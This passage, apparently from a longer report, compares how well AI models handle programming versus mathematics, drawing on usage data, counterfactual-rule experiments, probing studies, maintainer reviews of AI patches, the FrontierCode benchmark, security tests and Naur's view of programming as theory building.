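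### What company records leave out

Anthropic's study excludes sessions without a human participant, which it describes as a substantial share of activity, and it can't show whether anyone used the code afterwards. Outsiders have trouble checking these figures because a few companies hold the data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) notes that the public collections of conversations lean towards casual use.

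Records of use also contain only the requests that people thought worth making. Hamkins got wrong proofs from the systems he tried, and mathematicians with the same experience have little reason to keep asking. Programmers who learned in 2024 that models couldn't reorganise a large program would have stopped asking for it. The recorded requests may therefore be more standard than the work people do.

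People have begun to give coding agents longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines how people use Codex. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), 80.6% of the individual users sampled had made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than half an hour, and 25.6% had made at least one that would take more than eight hours. A model estimated these times, and the sample was 0.1% of the individual users who let OpenAI train on their requests. The figures count users with at least one long request, so they are weak evidence about the typical request. A long task can also consist entirely of routine steps.

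### Software work with no close match

*Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain et al., 2025) describes how much of a software engineer's job goes beyond writing short functions. It classifies tasks by how much of a program they involve, how difficult the logic is and how much a person has to take part. The harder tasks include large refactorings, which reorganise a program without changing what it does, and migrations, which move a program to another language or library. Engineers also have to design systems and choose between competing aims, such as speed and simplicity.

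Suppose a shop's software stores prices as decimal numbers, and its programmers want to store whole cents instead to avoid rounding errors. Each edit is a line or two of code familiar to any programmer. The hard part is finding every place that uses a price, including those where it is called "total" or "x", and deciding what to do with ten years of old records. By Gabel and Su's measure, the new lines would look entirely standard, but the job as a whole would have no match because no other shop has the same program.

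If models became good at programming because most requests are standard, they should do worse on unfamiliar work than on short, familiar functions. Their 2024 scores on HumanEval and on the York team's fresh GitHub issues suggest that they did. Fresh issues also involve far more code than HumanEval problems, so the drop reflects both unfamiliarity and size. By 2026, people were giving models long jobs even when the work was unfamiliar. Standard requests therefore explain the programming successes of 2022 to 2024 better than those of 2026.

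### Routine work in mathematics

Most of the mathematics that people bring to models is probably standard too. In its June edition, Anthropic found that mathematical queries were characteristic of coursework, though some came from work or personal projects. These queries were also among the requests that left Claude the least to decide. The report has no category for research mathematics.

It is harder to measure how much of a mathematics paper is routine. There seems to be no count for mathematics like Gabel and Su's for code, and matching text would work badly because two authors can prove the same lemma in different notation with almost no wording in common. A published paper also looks less routine than the work behind it because authors omit obvious steps, whereas a program has to include every step its libraries do not supply.

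Formal proofs are several times as long as informal ones, which gives a rough idea of how much authors omit. But some of the extra length comes from the demands of the formal language, and the omitted steps could be routine even if every printed step is new.

The June round of First Proof offers more direct evidence, since at least one of its problems, Problem 2, had a close match in the literature. But the organisers screened the problems in advance, which presumably removed many of the most routine lemmas, so the final ten can't show how common such lemmas are in an ordinary paper.

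Both subjects thus contain standard and unusual requests:

| How close the nearest match is | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Many people have done the same task | A script that renames photographs | A first-year exercise, such as Vatter's |
| The parts are familiar but the combination is new | A repair to a large program | A lemma that follows by adapting a published proof |
| No existing work shows how to do it | The design of a new kind of system | A conjecture that has resisted every known method |

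People usually compared standard programming with research mathematics. They judged models as programmers by the scripts they asked for every day, and as mathematicians by their attempts at research, whether the problem called for a yes-or-no answer or a whole new theory. Standard requests are common in both subjects, but programmers have a great many that are useful at work. A mathematics student's exercise is equally standard, but its answer is of little use to anyone except the student.

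## Experiments that change the wording or the rules

The third premise is that language models write without understanding, which does little harm to a program but ruins a proof. Linguists were already debating whether models understand language before models could write useful programs. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means. The paper defines form as everything observable about language, such as the marks on a page, and meaning as the link between form and something outside language, such as what the speaker intends to communicate. Training text contains only form, so on this view more of it doesn't help.

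"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes an imaginary octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to predict one islander's replies from the messages alone. The octopus could probably impersonate that islander in small talk. But if the other islander asked how to fend off a bear with sticks, it couldn't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks.

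Bender and Koller apply the same argument to code. They define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. They argue that a model could read all the Java on GitHub and still not know how to run a program if it never saw a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. They concede that real Java code contains unit tests, which pair inputs with outputs, so a learner that recognised the tests would have partial access to meaning. Reinforcement learning gives a model much more access, because each score comes from running the model's code. Informal proofs contain nothing like a unit test, so even this argument suggests that models would find programs easier to learn than proofs.

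In *Embracing change and resetting expectations*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2023) wrote that the stylistic signals he had used to "smell out" a hopeless argument were of little use with the fluent mathematics written by models, and that only a line-by-line reading could show whether it had any substance. Even the nonsense often mentioned relevant concepts, though, which an expert could sometimes work up into a correct and original argument. He expected the AI of 2026, combined with tools such as proof checkers, to be a trustworthy co-author. The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math* reports his later remark that the errors in flawed AI proofs are often subtle but turn out to be "really stupid" once a reader spots them.

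Researchers can test for understanding indirectly by changing a familiar task slightly so that the usual answer becomes wrong. A model that has learned only the usual text should still give the usual answer.

### A familiar proof for a slightly different problem

The first-year exercise that Vatter wrote about in September 2025 happens to be a test of this kind. Another, well-known exercise is to prove that any n+1 numbers chosen from 1 to 2n include two that are relatively prime. The pairs {1,2}, {3,4} and so on cover every number, so any n+1 of them must include both numbers of some pair, and consecutive numbers are relatively prime.

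In Vatter's exercise the numbers go up to 2n+1, and the extra number breaks this argument. When n is 4, someone could choose 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9 without taking both numbers of any pair. That choice includes relatively prime numbers, such as 8 and 9, but this doesn't follow from the pairing argument.

Besides the one-line ending that uses 1 and 2, a second short repair shifts each pair by one, giving {1}, {2,3}, {4,5} and so on up to {2n, 2n+1}. If the choice includes 1, then 1 is relatively prime to any of the others. If it doesn't, all n+1 numbers come from n pairs and the old argument works. Vatter never saw ChatGPT use this grouping.

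When GPT-5 Instant left out 2n+1, it correctly proved the shorter exercise, as one would expect from a model that reproduces a familiar text. Reproduction doesn't explain its false claim about even numbers, because there the model did address the leftover, but incorrectly. GPT-5 Thinking, the slower version, usually caught the flaw in its own draft, so it could compare an argument with the problem it had been given.

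Vatter says that students also go through a phase of copying the vocabulary of proofs without following the logic, but they leave it behind long before they can explain, as GPT-5 Instant could, which primes have the form x² + 3y². This is one teacher's experience with one problem, and the controlled experiments are better evidence.

### Swapped names and shifted counting in code

Python lets a programmer reassign the names of its built-in functions. Normally `len` returns the length of a value and `print` displays the value. After the line `len, print = print, len`, the names are swapped, so any code below that line has to use `print` to get a length and `len` to display a value.

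In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) took 1,000 functions from GitHub and put a line above each one that swapped the names of two built-in functions. They compared the probabilities that models gave to two versions of the function's body: the original, which the swap had made wrong, and a corrected one. Every model they scored this way gave the wrong version the higher probability. In two families of models, the larger ones favoured it more strongly than the smaller ones.

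Chat models don't provide probabilities, so Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed them both versions and asked which was correct. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose correctly less than 4% of the time and Anthropic's models 10 to 18% of the time, while guessing would have given 50%. Scores this far below chance mean the models were biased towards the usual code rather than just confused. Programmers would rarely swap these two names on purpose, though popular libraries do sometimes redefine built-in functions.

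In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed a rule that applies throughout Python, which counts positions in a list from 0. They invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that it counts from 1, as some real languages do. In the list 7, 8, 9, position 1 holds the 8 in Python and the 7 in ThonPy. GPT-4 had to predict what short programs would print, reasoning step by step. It got 73.5% right in Python and 24.8% in ThonPy.

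To check whether GPT-4 had understood the instruction, Wu and colleagues gave it much simpler ThonPy expressions, such as looking up one item in a list, and it got 90.9% of those right. It understood the new rule but couldn't follow it through a whole program.

GPT-4 also had to write ThonPy. On the 53 HumanEval problems whose standard Python solution fails under the new rule, its success rate fell from 82.5% in Python to 40.5% in ThonPy. With ten attempts per problem, at least one attempt passed the tests 64.9% of the time in ThonPy, so repeated attempts and a checker recovered more than half of the loss.

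Models of that period also had trouble with ordinary Python that they hadn't written themselves. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. The models had to either predict a function's output or find an input that would produce a given output. The benchmark included only problems that a good programmer should be able to solve in about a minute. GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs correctly when it answered immediately and 81% when it reasoned step by step.

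One function removes any "a"s from the end of a text, then any "e"s. With "xxxxaaee", the first step removes nothing because the text ends in "e", and the second leaves "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", as if the function removed both letters from the end in whatever order they appeared.

Gu and colleagues also tested WizardCoder, a version of Meta's Code Llama trained further on material generated by OpenAI's models. The extra training raised its HumanEval score from 53.7% to 73.2% but brought no comparable gain in predicting what code does. This is the best evidence in this group that a model can write working code without understanding it. Among models without such training, though, scores on the two tasks tended to rise together.

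### Altered arithmetic, logic and competition problems

Wu and colleagues also tested the same model on arithmetic and logic with altered rules. In the arithmetic test, it added two-digit numbers in different bases. In base 9, each place is worth nine times the one to its right, and the digits stop at 8. To add 27 and 45, you add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three units, so you write 3 and carry 1. The answer is 73, compared with 72 in base 10.

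For the logic task, the researchers rewrote the premises of some deductions to contradict common sense. For example, "all corgis are reptiles" and "all reptiles are plants" imply that all corgis are plants. Of the tasks, this one is closest to proof, since a proof has to follow from its assumptions whatever they are.

| Task (GPT-4, reasoning step by step except when writing code) | Usual rules | Altered rules | Share of score kept |
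|---|---|---|---|
| Predict what a program prints, counting from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 34% |
| Write a function, counting from 1 | 82.5% | 40.5% | 49% |
| Add two-digit numbers in base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 39% |
| Add two-digit numbers in base 16 | 98.2% | 74.0% | 75% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows from odd premises | 98.8% | 82.7% | 84% |

Performance fell as much on code as on arithmetic, and much more than on logic. Familiarity seems to have mattered, since models generally did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Examples helped too. After seeing 16 worked sums, GPT-4 got 88.4% of base-9 sums right.

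An altered task may also be harder in itself. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) breaks base-8 addition into three steps: converting the numbers to base 10, adding them and converting the result back. A model that works this way has to get all three right instead of one. Wu and colleagues accept that equal difficulty is hard to guarantee, and that people might also do worse on the altered tasks if they were short of time. A fluent typist makes mistakes on a keyboard with two keys swapped, without having forgotten how to spell. So a lower score on the altered task shows that habit plays a part, but not that the model relies on habit alone. Wu and colleagues conclude much the same, placing reasoning and reciting on a continuum. They found that models that did better on the usual tasks mostly did better on the altered ones as well.

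Later tests altered real mathematics problems. GSM-Symbolic, which researchers at Apple published in 2024, changes the names and numbers in 100 school word problems. This barely affected the strongest models, and GPT-4o's score went from 95.2% to 94.9%. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Such remarks reduced the models' accuracy by between 17.5% and 65.7%. People also tend to assume that a detail in a word problem is there for a reason, so part of this drop may reflect a sensible guess about what the question means.

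Changing the numbers lowers scores more on harder problems. Putnam-AXIOM (2025) varies problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates by changing their variables and constants. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model in the test, scored 41.9% on the originals and 19.6 percentage points lower on the variations. The method of solution mostly stays the same, so memory of the published solutions probably raised its score on the originals.

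MATH-Perturb, also from 2025, changes hard competition problems in two ways. The original method still works after a simple change, but a hard change is a small edit that makes it fail, as the extra number does in Vatter's exercise. The hard changes lowered the score of o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1-preview, by about 16 points. The paper reports that models applied a method they had learned without checking that it still worked.

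Language models are also biased toward likely text in tasks other than code and mathematics. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 decode a simple cipher that replaces each letter with another. It decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one, though the decoding rule was the same.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, compares how well models define a concept with how well they use it. Models correctly defined concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychology 94% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed to classify examples of it 55% of the time, and failed to produce or edit one about 40% of the time. GPT-4o, for instance, explained a rhyme scheme and then wrote a verse that broke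 it. The study suggests that a good definition is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person.

### Newer models

Most of these results describe models from 2023 and 2024. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest newer repetition for code in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They wrote programs in a small C-like language, gave each model a program and the language's complete formal rules, and asked it to work out the final value of every variable.

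In one version, the rules swap the meanings of familiar symbols, so + subtracts, − adds, and 2 + 2 is 0. In another, characters from an ancient Caucasian script replace the symbols, and only the rules define them. The table shows the share of programs, typically about 19 lines long, that each model got right.

| Model | Usual meanings | Exchanged meanings | Unfamiliar characters |
|---|---|---|---|
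| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning step by step | 78% | 2% | 38% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

The first three models did worse with familiar symbols given new meanings than with symbols they had hardly ever seen. If they had just been bad at following rules, both changes should have lowered their scores about equally, so the old meanings were evidently interfering. Nearly all the models could match the formal rules to plain descriptions of them, so the notation was probably not the problem. The way the rules were written still greatly affected some models' scores. With exchanged meanings, QwQ 32B, an open model, got 71% right under one style of rules and 7% under a more finely divided style that describes the same language.

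Gemini 2.5 Pro lost almost nothing on the short programs, so the weakness isn't built into every language model. But on computer-generated programs of about 800 lines, its accuracy fell from 69% with the usual meanings to 26% with the exchanged ones. The length of the calculation can't be the main cause, because Gemini got 85% right with exchanged meanings on programs that a model had translated from competition solutions. Those programs typically ran for 180 steps, against 190 for the computer-generated ones, but they were only about 106 lines long and far less tangled.

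Some of this difficulty might come from having to report every variable at the end. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets an easier task, in which a model only has to say whether a program runs without error and, if it doesn't, which rule it breaks. If the symbols for multiplication and division are swapped, for instance, an expression that normally multiplies by zero divides by zero instead and stops the program. The models still tended to follow the usual meanings instead of the rules they were given, and did worse as the programs got more complex. The study tested only open models, so the result doesn't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

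McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. It was still more accurate when the correct answer was a more probable piece of text, and it needed less reasoning in those cases.

Stronger models have also become good at working out unfamiliar rules by experiment. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved most of the Brainfuck problems once they could run their code, mainly by writing Python that generated the Brainfuck code. They weren't relying on a memorised Python trick, because when Sharma and colleagues had them write the generators in Rust instead, GPT-5.4 still solved 79 of the 80 problems and Opus solved 55.

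Another experiment varied how many times a model could run its code, from three to an unlimited number. Opus solved more problems as the limit rose. Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, solved about 4 of 80 problems however many runs it had. Unlimited runs should have helped Haiku too if trial and error could produce working programs without understanding. A model needs some idea of what went wrong to benefit from seeing its program fail.

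For mathematics, the First Proof rounds are a harder test than any change to a problem's constants, because the lemmas were unpublished and models had no finished proof to reproduce. GPT-6 Astra proved seven of the ten lemmas in October 2026, which a model that could only reproduce familiar proofs could hardly have done. In the earlier rounds, though, referees complained that models still sometimes proved an easier problem than the one they had been given.

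### Looking inside a model

All these experiments judge a model by its answers. Researchers can also look for signs of understanding in the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. In 2023 Charles Jin and Martin Rinard of MIT trained a small language model on programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each program followed a few examples of the grid before and after a run, but the training text never showed the grid partway through.

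Jin and Rinard then trained a probe, a much simpler model, to infer the robot's situation at each step from the language model's internal numbers. As the language model trained, the probe became more accurate and the language model wrote correct programs more often. The language model seems to have learned to keep track of what a program was doing, though it was trained only to predict the next token.

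A probe could in principle work out the robot's position itself, from traces of the commands so far. Jin and Rinard tested this by giving the commands new meanings, such as making a left turn a right turn, and training new probes to read the positions that would result. The new probes did worse. If the probes had been computing the positions themselves, they should have learned either set of meanings about as easily, so the original positions were probably already in the model.

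Bender and Koller have a good answer to this experiment, because its before-and-after grids are the kind of evidence about meaning that their argument excludes. But real code also comes with tests and sample outputs, so their strict argument doesn't describe how coding models learn.

A more worrying objection is that a model's internal picture may be partial and break easily. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on directions for taxi rides in New York. Its directions were almost always valid, but the street map they implied was badly wrong and included streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed about 1% of the streets, the model's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. Gemini's results with exchanged symbols look similar, because what it had learned worked well in short programs but failed in large, tangled ones.

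Jin and Rinard's method needs a record of the true state after each step, which running a program provides. Lean provides one for formal proofs by listing the goals that remain after every tactic. Informal proofs rarely state exactly what remains to be shown, so they provide less information for training either a probe or a language model.

### Whether mathematics suffers more

Altered tasks did not hurt models more in mathematics than in code, as they should have if a lack of understanding were the reason models trailed in mathematics. Models rely on familiar text in both subjects. In the one study that tested the same model on both, GPT-4 kept between a third and a half of its score on code and between 39% and 84% on arithmetic and logic. Later results come from different tests and are harder to compare, but they show the same pattern. The best model on Putnam-AXIOM kept about half its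 score when the constants changed, and o3-mini kept about two-fifths of its score when + and − were swapped.

The premise could still explain part of the gap if the same weakness does more harm in mathematics. Everyday programming seldom uses a language where + means minus, and the usual code is usually right. A research problem differs from the solved ones by definition, often in some small respect that makes the usual argument fail. But this explanation repeats the premise about standard requests, and it would apply equally to a programmer working on something new.

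The larger difference is that a ThonPy program that counts from 0 prints the wrong answer as soon as someone runs it, while testing Vatter's exercise wouldn't reveal the false step in GPT-5 Instant's proof. A computer could check the exercise for every n up to 10 in moments, but it would find no exception because the statement is true.

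## Studies of AI-written code in real projects

Running a program shows whether it gives the right output today. People who keep a program for years also need to read it, change it and trust it with other people's data. If models write code without understanding it, much of the damage may appear only years later.

Open-source projects are a good place to look for such damage because their maintainers read proposed changes line by line. Maintainers are the developers who decide which changes to merge into the official version of a program.

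### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked four maintainers to review patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation generator Sphinx, and one maintains the testing framework pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from GPT-5 and four Anthropic models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

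The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches, even after METR adjusted for how strict and inconsistent reviewers can be. METR had mixed in 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided every merge rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% merge rate would score 50%. The adjusted merge rates were on average 24 points lower than the models' test scores, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment.

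The 68% is uncertain because it is based on only 47 patches. If the true figure were 55%, the model in the example would score 62%, and if it were 81%, the model would score 42%. In either case, far more patches would still pass the tests than maintainers would accept.

METR sorted the rejected patches by the main reason for rejection. Some did not fix the issue, some broke other parts of the program, and others worked but were poorly written, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that had passed without fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would once have failed the tests failed only on quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved the quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality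 than the Anthropic models.

Only some of these rejections support the premise that models write code without understanding it. A patch that passes the tests without fixing the bug is good evidence of this, but a patch in the wrong style may show only that nobody told the model about the style. METR thinks better prompting could solve many such problems. The models also had one attempt each, while a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR therefore doesn't treat its result as a limit on what models can do.

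Other conditions favoured the models. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which would normally count against a contributor. The tasks were also small, with the human patches averaging about 17 changed lines.

METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the benchmark's tests. The result about passing patches does not depend on this assumption. To check it, METR had the maintainers review 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI's audit found many more faulty tests, but it looked only at tasks that o3 had repeatedly failed, which are more likely to have faulty tests.

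The gap between test scores and maintainers' merge rates might also have been growing, but the data are too noisy to show a trend. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores (standard error 5.5). Among only the models that led the field when they were released, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, the gap was shrinking.

### How FrontierCode scores a patch

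Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tried to build the maintainers' judgement into the scoring. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source developers wrote for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, because a contributor is supposed to work out the rest from the project.

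For each task, the maintainer writes a list of weighted criteria and marks as blockers those a patch must meet to be merged. A patch scores the total weight of the criteria it meets, or zero if it fails any blocker.

Suppose fixing the bug counts for 40%, breaking nothing else for 30%, readability for 20% and good names for 10%, and the first two are blockers. A patch that meets every criterion except good names scores 90%, but one that breaks another feature scores zero, even if it fixes the bug and is well written. The model's score is an average over several attempts at each task. Since no attempt can score more than 100%, the average can't exceed the share of attempts that pass every blocker. A score of 50% therefore means that at least half of the attempts were good enough to merge, by the maintainers' criteria.

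Several kinds of checker apply the criteria. Ordinary tests check what the program does, and the project's own tools check its layout. Another check limits which files and how many lines a patch may change. If the model has to write its own tests, the grader runs them on the original, broken program, where they should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the bug. A language model judges readability and similar qualities. Another model adapts the tests to the names in a patch, so that a correct fix doesn't fail for using an unexpected name, a fault OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

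One task comes from a C++ project that prints warnings in many places. The model has to write a single function, LOG_WARNING, that adds "warning:" to a message and sends it to the error channel, and then use that function for every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines to the error channel directly. The output is the same, so a test of the output would pass. But if somebody later changed LOG_WARNING to save warnings in a file, the file would contain only the first line of each long warning.

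The maintainers treated this as a blocker, although the program did exactly what the user asked. The task was to put all warnings under the control of one function, and the patch left most of each long warning outside it. Opus produced the right behaviour without carrying out the purpose of the change, which is close to what we would expect from the third premise.

### Scores from June to November 2026

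When FrontierCode appeared in June 2026, the best model, Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150. It scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, according to The Decoder. So most of the difference between 13.4% and 69.2% comes from the choice of very hard tasks, and less from strict grading. Days later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the hardest tasks.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, is harder than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average, and its tasks have 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if a request describes a bug in one part of a program and a related part has the same bug, the model should fix both.

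| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | not listed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | not listed |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

Franzen (2026) reports the scores for Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, with Carbon at a medium reasoning setting and Fable at a very high one. Fable scored lower at its highest setting, which cost an average of $44.70 per task.

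Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 were about 10 points apart on version 1.1 and 28 points apart on version 2.0. Models that do almost equally well on smaller jobs can differ greatly when they have to infer more from the project. Cognition contrasts its tasks with a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task that asks for a faster version of part of a Python library. That task specifies how the new version should treat unusual inputs, what it can leave out and how much faster it has to be. Cognition says models have become very good at following such careful specifications. Timbs similarly thinks the hard part of software is deciding what the specification should be.

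FrontierCode has some weaknesses as evidence. Cognition sells a coding agent. It keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the criteria. A language model makes some of the judgements. The benchmark's standards can also be stricter than the projects' own. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because reviewers had noticed a case that the merged change missed. One of Cognition's automated audits found a security hole in code that a project had accepted. METR's 68% is another sign that human code approved by maintainers is far from perfect.

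Results are similar on private company software. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test on code licensed from real businesses, with tasks such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. The best score in September 2026 was 38.8%, by Claude Fable 5.1. With only ten tasks, that score could easily be ten points too high or too low, but no model could have seen the solutions online.

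### Developers with and without AI

Before its merge study, METR had tested whether AI saves experienced programmers time. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of about five years. They listed 246 real tasks that they expected to take about two hours each. To compare the same developers' work with and without AI, METR chose at random whether they could use it on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

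In a study METR published in July 2025, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions and spent time reading and correcting them. They also knew their projects very well, including habits and past decisions that nobody had written down. Someone without that knowledge would have lost less by handing the work to a model, so the result doesn't carry over to beginners or small new programs. METR says its later merge study makes the slowdown "slightly less surprising". The best models of early 2025 could resolve 40 to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified by themselves, but many of those fixes would have needed more work before a maintainer accepted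 them.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, using some of the original developers and a group of new ones, and reported early results in February 2026. The original developers now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI and the new ones about 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included no change.

These estimates are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and those are likely the tasks on which AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. It decided to redesign the experiment because people had become so used to the tools that a fair comparison without them was hard to arrange.

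The developers' knowledge of their projects can't have changed much in a year, so the improvement presumably came from better models and more practice with them. The 2025 slowdown therefore reflected how capable the models were at the time. Neither trial measured what happened to the code afterwards, though, and a developer can save time today by merging code that takes a colleague a week to fix next year.

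### Security flaws in working programs

A program can also work for everyone who uses it as intended but fail when someone attacks it. Suppose a shop's website finds a customer's orders by pasting the name the customer types into a database command. An attacker can type a piece of a command instead, and the database will run it, perhaps returning everyone's orders. The safe version is about as long, and both versions pass tests that use only ordinary names.

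In 2025, Veracode, a company that sells security testing, tested more than 100 language models on 80 programming tasks. Each task could be done safely or with a well-known kind of security flaw. The models introduced a flaw in 45% of cases, and in over 70% of cases in Java. Newer and larger models wrote code that compiled more often, but they were no better at avoiding the flaws. This is consistent with models copying common patterns from their training data, which includes many unsafe database queries. Veracode chose tasks where a flaw was possible, so the rate for everyday code is probably lower.

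BaxBench, which researchers at ETH Zurich and elsewhere published the same year, separates working programs from safe ones more directly. Each of its 392 tasks is to write the part of a web application that runs on a server. The grader first tests whether the program works and then attacks it. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, produced a working program for 62% of the tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked.

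Both results are for models from 2025, and neither benchmark tested people on the same tasks, so the results don't show whether models write less secure code than programmers do. They do show that passing tests is weak evidence that code is secure. An attacker needs to find only one case the programmer forgot, just as a reader can find a flaw in a proof by finding one case its author forgot.

### Naur on programming as building a theory

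In his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gave a reason to expect trouble with code that nobody understands. He argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds, and that the program's text and documentation are secondary. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom having a theory means being able to do certain things intelligently, explain them, and answer questions about them.

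According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can explain how each part corresponds to something in the world, say why each part is the way it is, and respond sensibly to requests for changes. The last ability matters most, because fitting a new feature in well requires seeing how it resembles what the program already does.

Naur's main example is a compiler that one group had written and a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the full program text, the documentation and personal advice from the first group. Even so, several of its proposals ignored facilities that the compiler already had and added patches that would have spoiled its structure. The first group saw this at once and could suggest simple alternatives that fitted. When Naur later saw the compiler, other people had been changing it for years, and their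 shapeless additions had made the original structure useless.

Naur concludes that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. He thinks that nobody can fully rebuild the theory from the text, and that a new team may do better to start again.

The patch for LOG_WARNING is a small example of the damage he describes. It produced the right output but bypassed the structure that the function was supposed to create. After a hundred such patches, changing how warnings work would mean searching through every file.

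Scores on FrontierCode are nevertheless hard to reconcile with the strongest form of Naur's argument. A model starts each task with only the project's text to go on, much like his second group. If text could never convey enough of the theory, models should almost always fail to make changes that a maintainer would accept. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeds at least 49.1% of the time. One explanation is that most projects share much of their design with thousands of others, so a model has already learned a good part of the theory in training. However, FrontierCode tests only one change at a time, and Naur was describing the effect of many changes over years.

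His argument also applies to people who use models. The Claude Code users in Anthropic's study mostly decided what to do and left Claude to decide how to do it. Such users may know what their program is for but have little idea why its code is written the way it is. If the reasons for the model's choices are lost when the session ends, nobody has that part of the theory.

### Programs that nobody will change

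One reply to Naur is that many useful programs never need to change. Someone who wants to rename the photographs in a folder runs a script once and deletes it, and if the new names are right, it doesn't matter whether anyone understood the script. In February 2025, Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for accepting a model's code without reading it, which he thought was fine for throwaway weekend projects.

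It is uncertain how much AI-written code is disposable, because Anthropic's records don't show what happens to code after a session, but its figures for the purpose of each session allow a rough estimate. About 30% of Claude Code sessions were mainly for operating software, analysing data or writing documents, and these often leave no program to maintain. Another 40% were for repairing, exploring or planning changes to existing programs, which somebody had presumably wanted to keep. A quarter were for writing new code, which could be disposable or meant to last. By this estimate, disposable work is common but probably not the majority, at least among people who use a tool made for programmers. Ordinary ChatGPT users who ask for a short script probably throw away much more.

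When Anthropic surveyed its own engineers and researchers in 2025, they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude was work they would otherwise not have done, including small tools and experiments. Such a tool can be worth having even if it isn't as good as a programmer's best work. However, some throwaway scripts stay in use, and a script written for one month's accounts may still be producing them three years later.

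### What it means for code to work

The studies in this section apply different standards to the same kind of output, and most of these standards have a counterpart in mathematics.

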